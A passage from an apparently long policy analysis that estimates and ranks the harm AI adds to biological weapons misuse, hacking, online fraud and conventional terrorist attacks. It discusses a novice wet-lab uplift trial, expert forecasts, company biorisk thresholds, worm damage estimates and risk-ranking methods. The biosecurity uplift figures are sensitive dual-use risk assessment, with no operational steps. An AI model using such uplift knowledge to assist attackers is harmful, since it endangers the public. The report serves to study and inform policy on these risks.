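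This doesn't mean that the risk is now 1.5 percent, because the experts were guessing what a test score would imply about real attacks. An expert who thought AI would need five more years to reach that score may have imagined a much more capable AI. When the institute surveyed a different group later in 2025, after o3 had passed the test, the median forecast for a similar outbreak was again 0.3 percent.

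The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, they put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 1.25 percent. Their estimate fell to 0.4 percent if companies protected their models against users who try to get around the safeguards, and if the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The lower estimate also depended on the most advanced models staying proprietary, because a company can't maintain safeguards on a model that anyone can download and change.

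### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best direct evidence of what AI does for novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

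Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks. The difference was not statistically significant. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Other results suggest that AI did help somewhat. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The upper end would be a serious increase in ability.

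The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants received the equipment and materials, didn't have to hide anything, and practiced the steps separately instead of combining them into a full project. It was harder in other ways because they could work only during scheduled sessions and had to stop after eight weeks.

Forecasters had expected AI to help much more than it did. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) asked 77 people to predict the results.

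| Group | Forecast with internet only (median) | Forecast with AI and internet (median) |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst predictions even though they knew the most about this work. They may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner, but the groups were too small for firm conclusions. Across the two surveys, experts underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult virology test and overestimated how much AI would help a novice in a laboratory.

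After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. If a later trial found that 25 percent of people succeeded with AI and only 5 percent without it, the median forecast would rise to 0.7 percent. The forecasters therefore think even a fivefold improvement in the laboratory would only roughly double the risk from the original 0.3 percent, which fits Righetti's finding that other obstacles limit the effect.

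### How much protection does hands-on skill give?

Many skeptics argue that the main barrier to making a biological weapon is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from experience. The trial seems to support them. AI helped novices much more in a separate study of biology tasks done on a computer, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where it raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. If AI helps people answer questions but not finish the work, a lack of practical skill is an obvious explanation.

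But bad advice also contributed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, describe a reanalysis of the trial by SecureBio and RAND. They examined one task in which participants first had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, so a lack of practical skill seemed to have stopped the other 44.

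Laboratory notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several materials, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right materials and method in their last attempt. Among those 29, the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29), compared with 21 percent (12 of 56) for the whole group. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the AI models of mid-2025 had often given incorrect advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

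That is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but it doesn't show how much, because seventeen people chose correctly and still failed, and some of those who chose wrongly would have failed later anyway. Before this reanalysis, the median forecaster in the survey by Parry and colleagues expected 7 percent of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11 percent in 2030. Those forecasts now look too low, though only another trial could confirm that.

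Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) make a broader objection in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks, even without supervision, but learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. In their view, the simplest kinds of biological misuse require only basic skills.

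The trial gives this argument mixed support. The researchers expected one of the core tasks to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but 55 percent of the internet group succeeded at it. However, only about 7 percent of that group completed all three core tasks, even with everything they needed at hand. A lack of practical skill probably stops most novices who give up within a few weeks. It protects much less reliably against someone willing to practice for a year, and hardly at all against a trained biologist.

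### What companies have concluded about their models

Anthropic acts as if its best models could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's April 2026 safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, describes this lower threshold as "likely crossed." The company still considered the risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible" and added safeguards.

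Anthropic has been less sure about its higher threshold, which concerns help with novel weapons. It judged that the later Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic again concluded that Claude Opus 5 had passed the lower threshold but not the higher one.

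These judgments don't contradict the trial, because the AI models are newer and a company can treat a threshold as crossed because it can't rule out the danger. They also don't show that the conditions in Righetti's model hold. Those conditions require measured results from people, and Anthropic has added safeguards that Righetti's model assumes are absent.

Outsiders have found the process too vague. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an assessment of Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos 5.1, recommends that the company run more tests with human participants, develop new tests for the higher threshold and commission independent risk assessments. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* argues that many real decisions now fall between the two thresholds, and proposes warning levels that apply when AI removes particular obstacles to making a weapon.

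OpenAI is testing whether AI could do laboratory work itself rather than teach a person to do it. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory process the company's GPT-6.2 Astra could complete on its own, using harmless organisms. If real laboratories became automated enough for AI to run them, an attacker would need much less practical skill but would still need access to such a laboratory.

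### Materials and motive

Skeptics also point out that an attacker who can make a virus must still get the materials without alerting a supplier or the police, choose a virus that could cause an epidemic, and release it. One expert who reviewed Righetti's model noted that even state weapons programs struggled to turn pathogens into usable weapons. The model accounts for such obstacles by assuming that about three-quarters of the non-biologists who could make a virus would fail at practical steps, and that four out of five releases would not become epidemics. These figures are rough guesses, and experts disagree most about whether any virus described in published research could start an epidemic.

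Motive may be a stronger reason for doubt. Most terrorists don't try to kill as many people as possible, and a contagious disease could kill their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists toward chemical weapons and anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person. Righetti estimates that only about 8 percent of people who spent a month trying to make a biological weapon would continue for a year, plausibly because easier methods exist.

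However, lone attackers may have fewer allies to protect, and a few extreme ideologies welcome mass death. The public record may also miss attempts. It contains about eight US incidents this century involving ricin, a poison made from castor beans, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

If people who couldn't succeed tried as often as those who could, Righetti's estimates would imply two or three serious attempts a year worldwide to make a virus for an attack. The public record shows far fewer. One database contains only 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents of any kind between 1993 and 2024. Either most attempts stay secret, people without the skills rarely try, or the model overestimates how common the motive is. If it overestimates the motive by a factor of five, it overestimates the added deaths by the same factor.

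The misuse that Anthropic reported in September 2026 involved scientists and state-backed research groups, not lone novices, according to Leong's *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (2026). Anthropic could not determine whether their research was legitimate (Slashdot, *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons*, 2026), so the cases are weak evidence of any plan to attack. But trained scientists already have the practical skills that novices lack, and neither the laboratory trial nor Righetti's model measures how much AI could add to what a state program can do.

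## Which methods can rank threats as different as these?

No single method can reliably rank bombings, hacking and engineered epidemics, because people disagree about the facts, about which attacks belong in which category, and about what they value. A method that suits one kind of disagreement is often useless for another. Governments have mostly compared unlike threats with scoring grids and simple multiplication, and both can mislead badly here. Structured group discussion is better for questions of value, and forecasts are better for questions of fact, but only if it becomes clear fairly soon who was right.

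### Grids of likelihood and impact

A risk grid has rows for likelihood and columns for impact. Officials place each threat in a cell and prioritize those near the corner where both are highest. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, the public version of a classified assessment, uses this method and covers 95 risks.

According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They estimate how likely it is and score its impact from 1 to 5, based on the most severe effects on things such as human welfare, essential services and the economy. Panels of outside experts then review the result. Officials can include deliberate attacks in the underlying assessment without a minimum probability if there is credible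 evidence that someone has the intent and ability to attack and that the country is vulnerable, according to a government document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

| Risk in the 2026 register | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attack in a public place | 4 (significant) | More than 25% in two years |
| Cyberattacks | 3 (moderate) | 5–25% in two years |
| CBRN attacks (three entries) | From 2 (limited) to 5 (catastrophic) | Different for each entry |
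| Pandemic | 5 (catastrophic) | 5–25% in five years |

Terrorist attacks in public places score higher than cyberattacks on both scales. The Cabinet Office also judged in an entry from an earlier edition, *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, that terrorists in Britain were more likely to use knives, vehicles or homemade bombs than CBRN weapons.

But a threat's position depends partly on how officials divide it up. The 2026 edition added separate scenarios for cyberattacks on water and data infrastructure, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* lists another for police systems. If officials split a threat with a 30 percent chance into six equally likely, independent scenarios, each would have about a 6 percent chance and land one row lower, although the overall danger had not changed.

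The government also assesses malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, so a 25 percent chance is about 13 percent a year for a malicious risk and about 6 percent a year for any other risk.

The register also can't show how much harm AI adds. According to the guide, AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch, but each score covers the whole danger, and there is no second score for a world without AI.

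Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical grid may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of risks. It can give two very different risks the same rating, or give the smaller one a higher rating. Cox found that grids can be "worse than useless" when the frequent risks are mild and the severe ones are rare.

That is roughly the pattern here, since vehicle attacks are much more common than terrorist epidemics and kill far fewer people. To see what can go wrong, suppose a grid divides each scale into two bands, at a 50 percent chance and at 50 units of harm. It rates a threat "high" if the threat is in the upper band on both scales, "medium" if on only one, and "low" if on neither.

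| Invented threat | Chance | Harm if it happens | Grid rating | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 65% | 10 | Medium | 6.5 |
| Rare and severe | 10% | 65 | Medium | 6.5 |
| In between | 40% | 35 | Low | 14 |

The in-between threat has the lowest rating but more than twice the expected harm of either of the others. Someone comparing it with one of the others would correctly pick it as worse half the time by tossing a coin, but never by using the grid.

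The British grid is less crude. Most of its likelihood bands are five times as high at the top as at the bottom, so moving up a row roughly multiplies the likelihood by five. But if its impact bands are also fivefold, two threats in the same cell can differ by a factor of 25 in expected harm. The impact scale also stops at 5, so an event that killed 5,000 people and one that killed 5 million could both count as catastrophic. That is a serious drawback for biological misuse, where nearly all the expected harm comes from the largest events. The rule that excludes highly unlikely extremes removes some of those events before scoring.

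These faults matter less for the register's purpose, which is to help people prepare. A hospital needs a backup generator whether hackers or a storm cut off its power, so its managers can buy one without knowing which is more likely. They would need to know that to decide whether to spend more on computer security or flood defenses.

### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

The US Department of Homeland Security has often used a formula instead of a grid:

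*risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence*

Threat is the chance that someone attempts an attack, vulnerability is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. Expected harm, the product of attempts, success and harm, has the same structure, as do the SaferAI and Righetti models. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Homeland Security's Risk Assessment Methodology* describes how the department applied risk assessment to its grants to states, its main tool for influencing how they prepare for terrorism.

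The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that assessing risk from threat, vulnerability and consequence worked well for natural hazards. In a flood model, the threat is the amount of water in the river, the vulnerability is the chance that a levee fails under that load, and the consequence is the damage. Engineers have records of past floods, understand the physics and can compare their predictions with what happened. Even then, uncertainty by a factor of three to ten is common.

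For terrorism, the council concluded that the formula was a sensible way to organize the subject but "not an adequate calculation tool." One reason is that the three factors affect each other. If the most skilled attackers also choose the deadliest weapons, multiplying the averages for all attackers gives too low a figure. Analysts can reduce this error by treating each kind of attacker separately, as Righetti does with biologists and everyone else.

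Feedback is harder to fix because a terrorist, unlike a flood, may respond to defenses by switching targets or weapons. Cox raised this objection in another 2008 paper, *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*. He argued that analysts make mistakes when they assign a probability to what an intelligent attacker will do instead of modeling how the attacker pursues a goal and reacts to new information.

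Suppose an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible is choosing between a bomb and a vehicle. These numbers are invented:

| | Chance of success | Deaths if it succeeds | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb, with help from a chatbot | 30% | 20 | 6 |
| Bomb, after the chatbot refuses to help | 10% | 20 | 2 |
| Vehicle | 80% | 5 | 4 |

The attacker at first prefers the bomb. After the chatbot refuses to help, the attacker can do more harm with the vehicle, so the refusal prevents only two expected deaths. An analyst who assumes the attacker will still use the bomb will count four. Similarly, if a chatbot makes the bomb more effective and the attacker gives up the vehicle, AI has added two deaths, not six.

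Cox recommended models in which the defender acts first and the attacker then picks the best remaining option. These models are more realistic for a well-informed terrorist group than for an angry teenager fixated on one method. They also require the analyst to know what the attacker wants, which is among the least certain facts about biological attacks.

The National Research Council also found that the department's choice of terrorism experts depended on who was available, and that the assumptions behind their probabilities needed better records and testing. For some grants, officials cut the weight on threat from 0.20 to 0.10 so that the results would depend less on guesses about attackers. That made the priorities more stable, but it also meant that a change in terrorists' aims would hardly affect where the money went.

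*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI model poses too much cyber risk. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on those that lead to it. For example, analysts could link a model's score on a hacking test to the quality of phishing messages, and that quality to the share of people who fall for them. New evidence about one variable then changes the estimates for the others. Bayesian networks handle factors that depend on each other much better than plain multiplication does. But a standard network has no loops, so it can't by itself represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

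### Deliberative ranking

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method based on informed discussion. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, described it and tried it out on the health and safety risks at a fictitious middle school. In a later version for homeland security, the steps were:

1. Researchers choose the risks and the attributes that people may care about, such as deaths per year or how well individuals can protect themselves.
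2. They describe every risk on a summary sheet with the same layout.
3. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the risks.
4. Each participant ranks the attributes by importance. The organizers use this to calculate a new ranking of the risks, and the participant considers why it differs from the original one.
5. The group discusses the risks and agrees on a ranking.
6. Each participant gives a final individual ranking, which may depart from the group's.

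Comparing the direct and calculated rankings helps people notice inconsistencies. Someone who says that deaths matter most but ranks an oil spill first must either change the ranking or find a better explanation for it. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) reports a test of the method on 218 risk managers, in which the two kinds of ranking were reasonably consistent.

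In *Assessing Homeland Security Risks*, Lundberg and Willis (2015) describe ten hazards using 17 attributes and estimates from 137 documents. They warn that comparing hazards only by casualties would understate the risk of cyberattacks, which mostly cause other kinds of harm. Their estimates were less precise for terrorism than for natural disasters, and for some hazards the high and low figures differed by a factor of 100 or even 1,000.

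In the fall of 2012, 26 members of the public ranked these hazards in three workshops, each lasting five to six hours.

| Final rank | Hazard | Rank by expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pandemic influenza | 1 |
| 2 | Hurricanes | 4 (tie) |
| 3 | Earthquakes | 3 |
| 4 | Tornadoes | 4 (tie) |
| 5 | Terrorist nuclear detonation | 2 |
| 6 | Terrorist bombing | 7 |
| 7 | Toxic industrial chemical accident | 8 |
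| 8 | Oil spill | 9 |
| 9 | Anthrax attack | 6 |
| 10 | Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | 10 |

Even after hours of study, participants ranked bombings above both anthrax attacks and cyberattacks. Bombings were three places above anthrax attacks, although the best estimates on the participants' sheets gave anthrax attacks more expected deaths. This doesn't necessarily mean that people worry too much about bombs, because participants also considered 16 other attributes.

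The result provides little evidence about today's AI threats. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so it is a poor substitute for an engineered epidemic, and the cyber category covered attacks on critical infrastructure, not everyday hacking or fraud. The participants also weren't a representative sample of Americans.

Discussion brought participants' rankings closer together. In one workshop, the average correlation between two participants' rankings rose from 0.29 to 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In the other two, it rose from 0.44 to 0.54 and from 0.15 to 0.54. There was little sign that recent events had distorted the results. Hurricane Sandy struck between the first two workshops and had no significant effect on how people ranked hurricanes, though an effect could easily have gone undetected in such small groups.

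The groups still disagreed about nuclear terrorism, which they ranked first, third and sixth. Some participants thought a terrorist nuclear attack was very unlikely because only a government had ever used nuclear weapons, while others thought one was bound to happen eventually, and they could not determine who was right by discussing it.

*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compared deliberative rankings with a nationally representative survey about homeland security. The rankings were better informed and showed less evidence of bias. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how the Department of Homeland Security has since adapted the method to compare terrorism, smuggling and the spread of diseases across the border.

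The main weakness is that participants depend on whoever writes the summary sheets. If a sheet listed 12,000 deaths a year added by AI through biological misuse, people would probably rank that threat much higher than if it listed 100. The method can't establish how much harm there is, though it can help people decide how much each kind of harm matters to them.

### Scores from a workshop

In a 2020 exercise at University College London, experts ranked threats without such detailed preparation. In *AI-enabled future crime*, Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues collected about 20 ways criminals or terrorists might use AI over the next 15 years. At a two-day workshop, 31 people from universities, companies, the police and government sorted them by four criteria: harm to victims, profit for the criminal, how achievable the crime was and how hard it would be to stop.

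Participants ranked fake audio and video that impersonate people as the greatest concern. The top group also included driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. Participants put cyberattacks that use machine learning in the middle group, along with autonomous attack drones. The list did not include biological weapons.

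The workshop therefore ranked a dramatic vehicle attack above one form of hacking, though it also ranked phishing highly. It reasoned that one person could use driverless vehicles to carry out several attacks at once without recruiting drivers. Six years later, criminals routinely clone voices for fraud, but no terrorist is known to have used a self-driving car to deliver a bomb.

Scores like these are hard to interpret because the criteria don't fit all attackers equally well. Profit matters to a blackmailer but hardly at all to a suicide bomber, so including it pushes terrorism down the list. If organizers average the scores, an almost impossible crime can still rank high because it would be very harmful. Multiplying likelihood by harm avoids this, since an impossible crime then scores zero.

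The participants also gave no probabilities or dates, so nobody can calculate how accurate their ranking was. If there have been no known driverless attacks by 2035, they could reasonably say that they had only called such attacks concerning. The ranking is still a useful record of what experts worried about before ChatGPT.

### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

A forecast with a probability and a deadline can be scored, usually with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 70 percent chance scores 0.09 and someone who gave it 40 percent scores 0.36. Over many questions, these scores show whose judgment deserves more trust.

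Scoring forecasts against outcomes works well for online fraud, because the FBI publishes a new total every year, but it works badly for epidemics. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a terrorist epidemic at 0.1 percent and another puts it at 1 percent. Their estimates of expected harm differ tenfold, but if nothing happens that year, they score 0.000001 and 0.0001, where 0 is perfect. It would take about 250 years without an epidemic for the record to be ten times as likely under the lower forecast as under the higher one.

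Forecasters can disagree widely about catastrophic risks. Bridget Williams, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast these risks and tried to persuade one another. In a survey afterward, biological risk experts put the chance that pathogens would cause human extinction by 2100 at 1.01 percent, about 84 times the superforecasters' estimate of 0.012 percent. Only seven of these experts completed the survey, and the organizers had recruited some experts through groups concerned with existential risk.

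Forecasters also disagreed about which past events to count. Most counted only successful biological attacks, which gave a starting rate of zero for most of the bioweapons questions. Others thought attempts should count too. Yet the experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar answers about specific dangers, such as laboratory escapes and attacks with bioweapons. Either the experts feared some danger that the questions left out, or people in at least one group had not reconciled their overall estimates with their estimates for specific dangers.

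Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved quickly, so they may not be as accurate about rare disasters many years away. Williams suggests asking more questions that can be answered soon, such as what share of companies that make synthetic DNA will voluntarily screen their customers and orders. Such questions have already proved useful, because the results of the virology test and the laboratory trial exposed errors in experts' forecasts.

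### Matching the method to the disagreement

People who rank bombings, hacking and epidemics differently may need quite different things to resolve their dispute.

| Source of disagreement | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Is a hijacked driverless car a vehicle attack or a cyberattack? | One counting rule, plus a check of whether another rule changes the ranking |
| Facts | How many more people could make a virus with AI than without it? | Experiments, models with explicit assumptions and forecasts that resolve |
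| Values | Is a 1-in-1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths worse than 100 certain deaths? | Deliberative ranking with agreed facts |

Definitions should come first, because nobody can estimate the harm in a category without knowing what it contains. The Delphi study skipped this step when it combined weapons and cyberattacks in one category, so its participants may have appeared to disagree even though they agreed about every fact, or appeared to agree when they did not.

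Better facts won't resolve a disagreement about values. Two people could agree that bombings and epidemics have the same expected harm and still disagree, for the reasons Kaplan and Garrick gave, about whether the two threats are equally bad.

Lundberg and Willis note that the National Research Council advised against ranking all homeland security hazards on a single numerical scale, partly because their consequences are so different. That is a good reason to avoid publishing one final score, but a weaker reason to avoid numbers altogether, since people who only call a threat "serious" can't tell whether they disagree.

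### A proposed study of the facts

Nobody appears to have used one panel and one set of definitions to compare the harm AI adds across these threats. The hypothetical study below combines summary sheets like those from Carnegie Mellon, the two-world comparison in the SaferAI and Righetti models, and forecasts that resolve early.

The organizers would ask separately about bombings, vehicle rammings, hijacked vehicles, hacking, online fraud and biological attacks. They would count each event once, by how it harmed people, so a hijacked car that hit a crowd would count as a vehicle attack, with a note that it involved hacking. They would also ask about deaths from all deliberate attacks combined, because if AI mainly led attackers to switch from vehicles to bombs, the added bombing deaths would overstate its effect on the total.

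The panel would include specialists in each threat and generalist forecasters, because a panel of only biologists would know too little about ransomware, and specialists may overrate the danger they study. Every panelist would read the same evidence sheets and answer every question. People who disagree about the evidence would review the sheets before the panel saw them.

For each threat, panelists would estimate yearly deaths and financial losses in the real world and in a world where AI had stayed at its 2021 level. They would give the probability that deaths in a year exceed 10, 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million, and do the same for several levels of financial loss. The difference between the two worlds would be the estimated harm AI adds, and the separate probabilities would show the risk of rare disasters.

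The organizers would report deaths and dollars separately, then combine them using several dollar values per life, such as $2 million, $8 million and $20 million. If biological misuse ranked first at all three values, its rank would not depend on which of them was used. If hacking ranked first at $2 million and biological misuse at $20 million, people who value a life differently would disagree about the ranking, and a deliberative workshop would be the right next step.

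Panelists would also forecast results that should be known within about a year or two:

| Threat | Possible short-term question |
|---|---|
| Bombings | How much better will people with a chatbot do than people without one in a randomized trial of harmless planning and troubleshooting tasks? |
| Vehicle attacks | In how many fatal rammings will court records or official reports describe AI help with planning? |
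| Hacking | How quickly will attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws in widely used software? |
| Online fraud | What AI-related losses will victims report to the FBI? |
| Biological misuse | What share of novices will succeed, with and without AI, if researchers repeat the laboratory trial with newer models? |

The organizers would have to give the randomized trials more weight than FBI complaints and court records, which show only that AI was involved.

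They would also ask in advance how each result would change a panelist's main estimate. Suppose a panelist expects AI to add 4,000 deaths a year through biological misuse if at least 20 percent of novices succeed with AI in the new trial, but only 300 if fewer do. If she thinks the two results are equally likely, her estimate for now is 2,150, and it should move to 4,000 or 300 once the trial is over. If another panelist's estimate would stay at 300 either way, their disagreement is about something other than laboratory skill, perhaps how many people would attempt an attack.

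The hardest question to settle would be how many people would start an epidemic if they could. Researchers can count prosecutions and known plots, but they can't run a trial to find out. The panel could narrow its estimates for hacking and fraud within a few years, but its estimate for biological misuse would still depend heavily on a guess about motive.

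## How do the three threats rank on current estimates?

The ranking depends on the measure. AI has probably added the most harm so far through online fraud, and the worst single event it could help cause is an engineered epidemic. The expected harms of biological misuse and cybercrime (hacking and online fraud together) are too uncertain to rank against each other. Conventional attacks usually come last, although they account for most of the deaths linked to AI misuse.

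### Putting a price on a death

Comparing an epidemic with a wave of fraud requires converting deaths into dollars or dollars into deaths. Economists usually do this with the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $87.50 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $8.75 million and, on average, prevent one death. Righetti uses that value, which is based on US government guidance and adjusted for inflation. At $8.75 million each, 12,000 deaths come to $105 billion, which Righetti rounds to $100 billion.

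A government that spends $10 million on a barrier expected to save one life, when it could have prevented $10 million of fraud, has already weighed a life against money. Some people object to putting any price on a life, but stating the price at least lets others dispute it.

A more practical objection is that rich people can pay more than poor people to avoid risk. If the value assigned to a death depends on income, a death in Nigeria counts for a small fraction of a death in Ohio, which would lower the estimated harm from terrorism because most of its victims live in poor countries. Using the American figure everywhere avoids this, but that figure exceeds what most of the world could pay. Unadjusted dollar totals also give too little weight to fraud against the poor because, as Righetti points out, losing $100 hurts a Kenyan farmer much more than a New York banker.

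The dollar value assigned to a death also depends on whether a death at 80 counts as much as a death at 20. One method that Righetti cites values each lost year of life at $100,000. Epidemic victims lose about 30 years on average, which gives $3 million per death. If bombing victims were younger and lost 45 years each, the figure would be $4.5 million.

Finally, the amounts people pay to avoid small risks may tell us little about how they value preventing catastrophes. At $8.75 million a death, an epidemic that killed 100 million people would cost $875 trillion, about eight times what the world produces in a year. Nobody could pay that much, so the figure doesn't measure what people would be willing to pay to prevent the epidemic.

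### The estimates on one scale

The table below puts the main yearly estimates on a common scale by valuing each death at $8.75 million. The estimate for conventional attacks starts from the 5,582 deaths from terrorism in 2025 reported in the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026). That total includes shootings, so it overstates deaths from explosives and vehicles alone.

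| Threat and assumption | Added deaths | Value | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional: terrorism deaths rise 10% | 558 | $4.9 billion | Invented increase on a real total |
| Conventional: terrorism deaths rise 100% | 5,582 | $49 billion | Invented increase on a real total |
| Conventional: AI gets the blame for every death in known AI-linked attacks | About 70, over several years | $0.6 billion | Recorded deaths, but AI may have caused none of them |
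| Cybercrime: losses rise 20% | Not estimated | $100 billion | Invented increase on an estimated total |
| Hacking: major computer worms only | Not estimated | $1 billion to $10 billion | Model of AI that can supply rare hacking skills, without safeguards |
| Biological: one estimate | 12,000 | $105 billion | Model of AI that can teach laboratory skills and help plan, without new safeguards |
| Biological: median of that estimate's reviewers | 6,000 | $53 billion | Same model, different judgments |

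The estimates for biological misuse and cybercrime are almost equal, at around $100 billion each, largely by coincidence. Lukosiute and colleagues started from $100 billion because the safety frameworks of leading AI companies had used damage of roughly that size to define a catastrophe. They then calculated that cybercrime would have to rise by 20 percent to add that much, but did not predict that it would. The true rise could be far smaller, and it can't be measured with current data.

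The biological figure is conditional, so expected harm is that figure multiplied by the chance that its conditions hold. At a 30 percent chance, for example, $105 billion becomes about $32 billion, plus whatever harm AI adds if the conditions don't hold. The worm estimate needs the same correction, with a different probability.

For conventional attacks, the 10 percent case already looks high compared with the record. It implies 558 added deaths a year, eight times as many as in all known AI-linked attacks combined. That is possible only if most of the victims died in attacks that nobody has publicly connected to AI, perhaps in places such as Nigeria or Burkina Faso. But 2025 had the fewest terrorism deaths since 2007, and the same 10 percent rise would have added about 1,100 deaths in 2015, when terrorism was at its peak.

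The biological and conventional figures are both in deaths, so comparing them doesn't require putting a monetary value on a life. Terrorism deaths would have to more than triple to add 12,000 a year. Even a return to the 2015 peak would add fewer than 6,000.

### Past harm, expected harm and the worst case

| What is being ranked | Order, from most harm to least |
|---|---|
| Harm so far, in dollars | Online fraud, conventional attacks, biological misuse |
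| Deaths so far | Conventional attacks, biological misuse |
| Expected yearly harm, using the assumptions above | Biological misuse and cybercrime about equal, then conventional attacks |
| Worst single event | Biological misuse, hacking, conventional attacks |

Fraud ranks first on past harm because victims reported $893 million in AI-related losses to the FBI in 2025 alone, and most victims never report. The deaths in known AI-linked attacks, spread over several years, are valued at about $600 million. Neither figure measures how much of the harm AI caused. No known attacker has killed anyone with an AI-aided biological weapon. The first two rows leave out hacking where nobody has measured the harm AI added, though an attack on a hospital could kill patients.

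To estimate the worst case in hacking, Halstead and Righetti asked how much damage the two big worms of 2017 could have done. WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours before a researcher triggered a kill switch in its code. Infections had been doubling about every 1.2 hours. If the worm had spread at that pace for another eight hours, infections would have reached 24 million and damage $210 billion. If it had spread for another 13 hours instead of eight, damage would have reached $3.9 trillion.

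They consider the higher figures implausible. Victims would have disconnected their machines, and a company that has already shut down loses little more when the rest of its computers fail. They therefore also tried other methods:

- A Ukrainian minister said that NotPetya, the second worm, had cost the country 0.5 percent of its yearly output. The same share of world output would be $408 billion.
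- An official said that it had destroyed 5 percent of Ukraine's computers. Replacing 5 percent of the world's computers would cost $25 billion, according to the published table, though the table's own inputs (100 million computers at $500 each) give $50 billion.
- The insurer Lloyd's described three imaginary worms that would cause between $85 billion and $193 billion in damage.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worst-case cyberattack would do around $100 billion in damage. That estimate reflects computers as they were in 2017, and security has improved since. The week-long blackout in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* would do about as much damage.

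An epidemic could be far worse. In Righetti's model, an engineered epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average and also costs the world economy $1.4 trillion through lost work, travel and trade. That economic loss is about 14 times the loss from the worst-case worm, so a biological attack would rank first even without counting the deaths. The hijackers of September 11, 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people, a loss of about $26 billion if each death is valued at $8.75 million.

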